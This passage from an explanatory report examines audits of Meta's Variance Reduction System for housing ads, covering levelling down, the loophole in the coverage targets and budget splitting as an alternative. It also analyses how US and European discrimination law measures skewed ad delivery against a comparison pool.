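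For the hair ad, they also looked at which groups lost out. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS. In another, one group lost a good deal and the other didn't gain correspondingly. (The published paper had miscalculated the figures for men. These results are from the corrected version, and the correction didn't change the paper's conclusions.)

Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down: making outcomes more equal by making the better-off group worse off. With invented numbers, suppose an ad gets 600 impressions from men and 400 from women, and the eligible ratio is 50%:

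| | Men | Women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 600 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Moving 100 impressions to women | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Removing 200 impressions from men | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The two corrections count equally under the settlement, because it measures only proportions. The second removes 200 chances to see an apartment ad without making any woman better off.

Imana and colleagues cite Baumann and others (2024), who had already found in simulations of simplified ad markets that fairness rules can have this effect unless total impressions must stay at least as high as before. The settlement had no such requirement. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta adopt one, or bear part of the cost by changing how it scores or prices these ads.

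Six pairs of $20 ads are too few to show how often levelling down happens with real housing ads. The hair ad is also unusual, since a White man who misses it loses very little. But average reach across all six ads fell, which also suggests levelling down.

### Passing the test without reaching more people

Even without levelling down, an ad can pass while most of one group never sees it. In Imana and colleagues' example, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex gets 100 impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women. If people are counted instead of impressions, women are 1% of the audience and the variance is 0.49.

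Nobody has shown that the VRS produces anything so extreme, but the way it counts impressions could push delivery in that direction. If too few of an ad's impressions have gone to women, showing it again to a woman who has already seen it helps as much as showing it to one who hasn't, and the women who use the apps most provide the most opportunities to show it. Counting people instead of impressions would remove this pressure, but the baseline would then have to change too, as discussed earlier.

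Coverage has a similar weakness because it counts each ad equally, whether the ad has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets by correcting small ads without correcting the biggest ones.

To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads that ran in the US in 2024 and had about 1.3 billion impressions in total. They chose political ads because Meta publishes spending and impression figures for them. The target for race allows 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% threshold. Leaving out a random 19% of the ads in the sample would exempt about 250 million impressions from the correction, while leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 1.03 billion, or 79% of the total. For the 5% threshold, which 39% of ads may exceed, leaving out the largest 39% would exempt 90% of impressions.

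This is a gap in the rules rather than evidence of cheating, and housing ads may not vary in size as much as political ads do. Timmaraju and colleagues say Meta deployed the VRS for housing ads to all users in the US. Guidehouse's figures also show no sign that larger ads did worse. In mid-2024, coverage by race at the 10% threshold was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, compared with 83.8% for all ads with at least 300. That difference doesn't settle the matter, because larger ads are less affected by chance and should do better anyway, and a cutoff at 1,000 impressions doesn't show how ads with a million performed.

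Guidehouse could have checked directly, because it had the number of impressions for every ad. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer do so, and that future agreements set separate targets for ads of different sizes.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) turned these criticisms into a list of minimum standards. Two researchers who worked on the Imana study gave feedback on the report, so it isn't independent confirmation of their findings. But Ebadolahi goes further than they do by asking that fairness goals not depend on earlier ad delivery. The settlement's baseline, which weights users by the ads Meta recently showed them, would fail that standard. Ebadolahi also wants the rules to cover insurance, education and health care.

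### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler way to balance an ad's audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They made this comparison 36 times, with the same six ads.

Splitting the budget reached more Black users, White users, men and women than the VRS did in the great majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person. It is also easy to explain to an advertiser, who can see how much money went to each group. The VRS changes bids without reporting the changes or what they cost.

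The experiment shows that Meta's method wastes some reach, but the alternative isn't ready to replace it:

- **Equal spending doesn't produce equal delivery.** The state agency that split its Google budget between men and women had this problem.
- **An equal split can be the wrong target.** In El Paso, giving half of a landlord's budget to non-Hispanic users would badly overserve them. Meta would have to divide the money according to the eligible ratio and then allow for differences in price, which makes the method less simple.
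- **Advertisers can't do it themselves.** Most don't know the race of the people in their audience, and Meta's rules stop them from targeting housing ads by sex. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using its own estimates of race.
- **The groups multiply.** Two sexes and the settlement's four racial categories make eight campaigns, so a $20 budget would give each one $2.50. Two age groups would double that to sixteen campaigns with $1.25 each.

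Another limitation is that Imana and colleagues compared budget splitting with the VRS rather than with an ordinary ad. The VRS ads in the first experiment reached about 10% fewer people than uncorrected ones, so a method can outperform the VRS and still reach fewer people than an ordinary ad. Imana and colleagues present budget splitting as an example of what might be possible rather than as a finished solution, which is about what the evidence supports.

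Austin's post, where Meta has published updates on the system, contains no answer to any of this. As of July 2026, its latest update was from December 2023, when Meta said Guidehouse had again confirmed its compliance.

### Is the VRS still running?

Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it kept the VRS after court oversight ended on June 27, 2026. Meta still requires advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads, but that doesn't show the VRS is still in use, because the declaration also triggers the targeting limits.

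Meta has some reasons to keep the system, since it has already built it and dropping it would invite criticism and perhaps new lawsuits. But the VRS makes ads less efficient for advertisers, and no court now requires Meta to reach any level of coverage. Meta could also leave the system on but make smaller corrections, and advertisers wouldn't be able to tell. The job and credit ads are the best guide to what this might look like, because Meta never had to meet targets for them. In the one test available, the voluntary version left most of the skew in place.

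An outsider could check fairly cheaply whether Meta still corrects housing ads by repeating the paired test. The 72 ads in the first experiment had budgets of $20 each, for a total of $1,440. Meta probably still makes the correction if the hair ad reaches a much less heavily Black audience with a housing label than without one, and has probably stopped if the two audiences now look alike.

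## Does the law treat a departure from this baseline as discrimination?

The law does not treat a departure from the eligible ratio as discrimination by itself. The ratio became a legal standard only through a settlement between Meta and the Justice Department over housing ads. The settlement set no test for other companies or for a tenant's own lawsuit against Meta.

A federal court approved the U.S. Department of Justice agreement on June 27, 2022, but it would have become void at the end of that year if the two sides hadn't agreed on targets for the VRS. They did agree, so it ran for four years. There was no admission or finding of liability.

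Even while the agreement was in force, a single skewed ad did not break any rule. A housing ad with a racial variance of 0.30 only counted against coverage. If coverage fell below a target, Meta had to explain why and fix the problem. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure that might end in court.

In exchange, the government gave up its existing Fair Housing Act claims over the conduct in its complaint and promised not to sue on the same allegations during the agreement's term. That promise expired with Meta's duties, and it never bound private plaintiffs or the states.

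A plaintiff challenging skewed ad delivery has to rely on ordinary discrimination law, under which showing a statistical disparity is only the first step in proving a claim.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently on purpose. Disparate impact requires no such purpose, because a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. HUD's regulation sets out three steps for a disparate impact claim about housing:

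1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

Congress wrote similar steps into the employment discrimination statute in 1991. For housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). It also warned that a statistical gap isn't enough unless the plaintiff can point to a defendant's policy that caused it.

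A 15-point gap like the one in the earlier apartment ad would help only with the first step. Meta could reply at the second step that predicting who will click keeps ads cheap for landlords and relevant for users.

The VRS would matter most at the third step. A plaintiff could argue that Meta built a less discriminatory way to deliver housing ads and ran it for years. Meta could answer that the alternative serves its interests less well, citing the finding by Imana and colleagues that ads with the housing label cost about 12% more per thousand people reached. A court would have to decide whether that cost is too high, but Meta would struggle to argue that no alternative exists.

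### How courts choose the comparison pool

To show disproportionate harm, the plaintiff has to compare the people affected with a larger group. The leading case is *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), in which the federal government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. The trial court compared the district's teachers with its pupils, very few of whom were Black, and found no sign of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market.

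That left open how far the market extended. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black:

| Labor market | Black share of qualified teachers | Expected Black hires | Actual Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

A shortfall of more than two or three standard deviations is hard to attribute to chance, so the outcome could depend on whether the pool should include teachers in the city. The city had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide.

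*Hazelwood* was about intentional discrimination, but courts also use its reasoning in disparate impact cases. The Court made an exception for jobs such as driving a truck, where the general population can be a good comparison because many people have the skill or can readily acquire it. This exception would probably cover the parcel company's van drivers, but it wouldn't cover an engineering firm's designers.

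The housing case *Betsey v. Turtle Creek Associates* (1984) is closer to the problem of ad delivery. The owners of a Maryland apartment complex wanted to make one building adults-only and told families with children to leave. Tenants argued that this disproportionately affected racial minorities. The federal appeals court considered only the building's existing tenants, because the owners had applied the policy to them, and did not require proof of any effect on people outside the building. Notices to leave had gone to 54.3% of the non-White tenants and 14.1% of the White tenants.

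### Would the eligible audience qualify?

A plaintiff challenging Meta's delivery could base a good argument on *Betsey*. Meta applies its delivery system to the users who fit the landlord's settings, just as the owners applied their policy to the building's tenants. Delivery can't exclude people outside those settings, because they already had no chance of seeing the ad.

Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the defendant was liable, but the plaintiff could also quote Meta's published account of the system, in which Meta calls the eligible audience the right baseline.

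Meta would probably cite *Hazelwood* in response. An eligible audience for a nursing job includes thousands of people who aren't nurses, and Meta could argue that only the nurses belong in the comparison. This objection is serious for skilled jobs and for loans with strict financial conditions, but weaker for a van-driving job or an ordinary apartment. It also wouldn't help Meta much unless the company could show that qualified people were distributed differently from the eligible audience as a whole.

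On other points the two sides might swap positions. Meta would prefer the eligible audience to the city's population as a baseline, because it then wouldn't be held responsible for who uses Facebook or for the area the landlord chose. That baseline fits the Supreme Court's requirement in *Inclusive Communities* that the defendant's own policy cause the gap. Meta might still argue that a clothing shop's bids caused part of the gap. The plaintiff would reply that Meta designed the auction and chose to sell housing ads through it.

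A plaintiff challenging the advertiser's targeting should reject the eligible audience as a baseline, because the targeting can distort it. If the property company uploads a list of mostly White former tenants, the practice at issue is the use of that list, and the company applied it to everyone who might have wanted an apartment. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) supports this reasoning. Alabama required prison guards to meet minimum heights and weights, and argued that the proper comparison was with actual applicants. The Supreme Court disagreed, because women who knew they fell below the minimums might never have applied.

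The legally appropriate pool therefore depends on the practice being challenged. The eligible audience is a fairly good baseline for a claim about delivery but a very poor one for a claim about targeting.

A court would still be unlikely to adopt the settlement's formula whole. Discrimination cases usually count people, not impressions. Courts also tend to ask whether a gap could be due to chance, which the settlement's fixed thresholds don't do. Here are two invented ads:

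| | Small ad | Large ad |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 300 | 30,000 |
| Women's eligible ratio | 50% | 50% |
| Women's delivery ratio | 44.7% | 49% |
| Variance | 0.053 | 0.01 |
| Meets the 5% threshold? | No | Yes |
| Standard deviations from the baseline | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The small ad misses the settlement's stricter threshold, although its gap could easily be due to chance. The large ad easily meets the threshold, but its gap is statistically significant. A judge might still find a one-point gap too small to matter, since significance in a large sample doesn't mean that anyone suffered much harm. The last row treats every impression as independent, and repeated impressions to the same person would lower both figures.

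### What Washington has changed since 2025

The federal government negotiated the eligible-audience baseline but has since come to oppose disparate impact liability, the legal theory that would give the baseline the most force. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in a proposed rule (HUD, 2026). The order governs how agencies use their powers, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

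In April 2024, HUD warned in guidance on housing and credit ads on digital platforms that the Fair Housing Act could apply to a platform's delivery of ads as well as to an advertiser's targeting. The department withdrew the guidance effective September 17, 2025, and announced the withdrawal publicly in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). In the notice, HUD tells people not to rely on the guidance and urges anyone who may have broken the Act while following the withdrawn documents to correct the problem immediately.

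The guidance was never binding, which limits the effect of its withdrawal. According to the same notice, HUD will still enforce the text of the Act, and people can sue in federal or state court within two years of a discriminatory practice. But platforms have lost the government's most specific account of how the Act might apply to ad delivery.

In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its regulation containing the three-step test and leave disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act to the courts. It said its rules had imposed a presumption of discrimination "when any variance in outcomes exists". This overstates what the rules did, because a plaintiff has to prove that a practice caused the gap, and the defendant can then justify the practice.

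HUD's better argument is that its regulation carries less weight since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD says the repeal would change nobody's rights or obligations. This is right in a narrow sense, since *Inclusive Communities* would remain in force. But judges would have to work out the steps and burdens of proof from past cases, and the results may differ across the country.

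The repeal was still a proposal in August 2026, when HUD (2026) issued a supplement and reopened public comment for 60 days. HUD doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. The supplement concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money, and would align HUD's rules with a change the Justice Department made in December 2025.

In the supplement, HUD argues that disparate impact rules push organizations into "racial balancing", that such balancing amounts to intentional discrimination, and that the racial categories in these measurements are arbitrary. Someone could still use these arguments to claim that Meta's correction, the VRS, is itself unlawful because it steers ads towards a target mix of four racial categories.

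Meta would have good answers. The VRS doesn't receive any user's race as an input, and it corrects a skew in Meta's own delivery rather than reserving homes for anyone. The constitutional part of HUD's argument applies to governments, not private companies, and no federal agreement now requires Meta to run the system. But a cautious lawyer at Meta might see more risk in keeping it now than in 2022.

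HUD's enforcement priorities have moved the same way. According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), HUD will put claims of intentional discrimination ahead of those based on disparate impact. When an ad has neutral targeting settings but skewed delivery, intent is seldom clear, so HUD is likely to bring few such cases.

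### Credit ads have lost more protection

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove disparate impact and limit special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026.

It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which is the part closest to advertising. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says the old ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. This is one side's description, since Rouzer was writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents opponents of the rule.

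The CFPB had more freedom to act on credit than HUD has on housing, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. In *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006), a federal appeals court only assumed for the sake of argument that it does. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

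Courts may soon have to decide, because the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the CFPB's rule in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

The law now depends heavily on the kind of loan. A mortgage ad is also a housing ad, so a plaintiff can still bring a disparate impact claim about its delivery under the Fair Housing Act. To bring the same claim about a credit card ad, the plaintiff would first have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

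### State law and the college-ads lawsuit

States have their own civil rights laws, which a federal agency can't rewrite. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment and other fields. They affirmed that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

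The first obstacle in a suit against a platform is often Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. Meta argues that ads are other people's content. A California appeals court rejected that defense in September 2023, in a case brought by Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who said Facebook had withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The Verge Today's *Facebook biased ad algorithm aclu court* reports that the court allowed her claim under the state's civil rights act to proceed. Her case involved advertisers' use of age and gender settings as well as Facebook's delivery, so it doesn't isolate discrimination in delivery, which the eligible audience is used to measure.

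A case in Washington, D.C., comes much closer. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a local court over college ads. The group's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to White users. The audit of college ads had found this pattern the year before. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* calls the lawsuit one of the few that focus solely on delivery.

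The group relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, so the changes at HUD and the CFPB don't affect it. Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025. Her decision, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, makes three points that other plaintiffs could use:

- **Delivery can be a service.** The group argued that personalized ads are a service Meta provides to its users, and that Meta denies Black users equal enjoyment of it. Meta wanted the judge to apply a narrower rule about ads that announce a refusal to serve someone. She held that this rule didn't fit, because nobody had complained about the ads' wording.
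- **The algorithm can be the practice.** A disparate impact claim has to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The judge accepted the delivery algorithm as the practice.
- **Section 230 doesn't cover steering.** The alleged harm came from Meta's decision about who would see each ad, not from what the colleges wrote. It made no difference that without the colleges' ads there would have been nothing to steer.

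The order doesn't show that Meta discriminated, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. As a trial court's decision, it also doesn't bind other courts. Meta also objected that the complaint gave no figures for how many Black users in the District had received the ads, but the judge treated that as a matter for later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in September 2025.

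Judge Williams didn't have to choose a comparison pool either. She described the disparity as Black users being more likely than other users to see certain ads. This compares rates among people on the platform, a group closer to the eligible audience than to the District's population, but she didn't consider who had been eligible for each ad or how many ads they usually saw. If the case reaches trial, the two sides will probably have to argue about both points.

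### The Dutch and French decisions

Two public bodies in Europe have gone further than any US court by finding that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminates. Under EU law, the relevant theory is indirect discrimination, which applies when a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the defendant can't justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Once the complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove there was none.

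Both decisions began with experiments in which the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. For example, Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report on the website of the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Women's rights groups in both countries took the results to their national equality bodies.

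The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta hadn't shown that its algorithm was free of prohibited sex discrimination. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the institute thought Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the skew. The institute told Meta to revise the algorithm, but its rulings aren't legally binding.

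France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system indirectly discriminated by treating users differently because of their sex, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A spokesperson said the company was "assessing our options", according to the fuller Reuters text on LexisNexis.

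The published accounts describe the two bodies comparing the shares of men and women who saw ads for stereotypically male and female jobs. This is simpler than calculating an eligible ratio, and the accounts don't report that either body calculated anything like one. A US court following *Hazelwood* might have asked how many qualified mechanics are women. In the Dutch case, at least, Meta had to show that its algorithm didn't discriminate.

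The simpler comparison can still show that an ad departed from its eligible audience, even when the makeup of that audience is unknown. Suppose a mechanic job ad and a teaching job ad have identical targeting and run at the same time, so they share one eligible ratio. Men receive 90% of the mechanic ad's impressions and 10% of the teaching ad's. If the eligible audience is 50% men, each ad has a variance of 0.40. If it is 70% men, the variances are 0.20 for the mechanic ad and 0.60 for the teaching ad. The two variances add up to at least 0.80 for any baseline, so at least one ad must be 40 points or more away from the eligible ratio.
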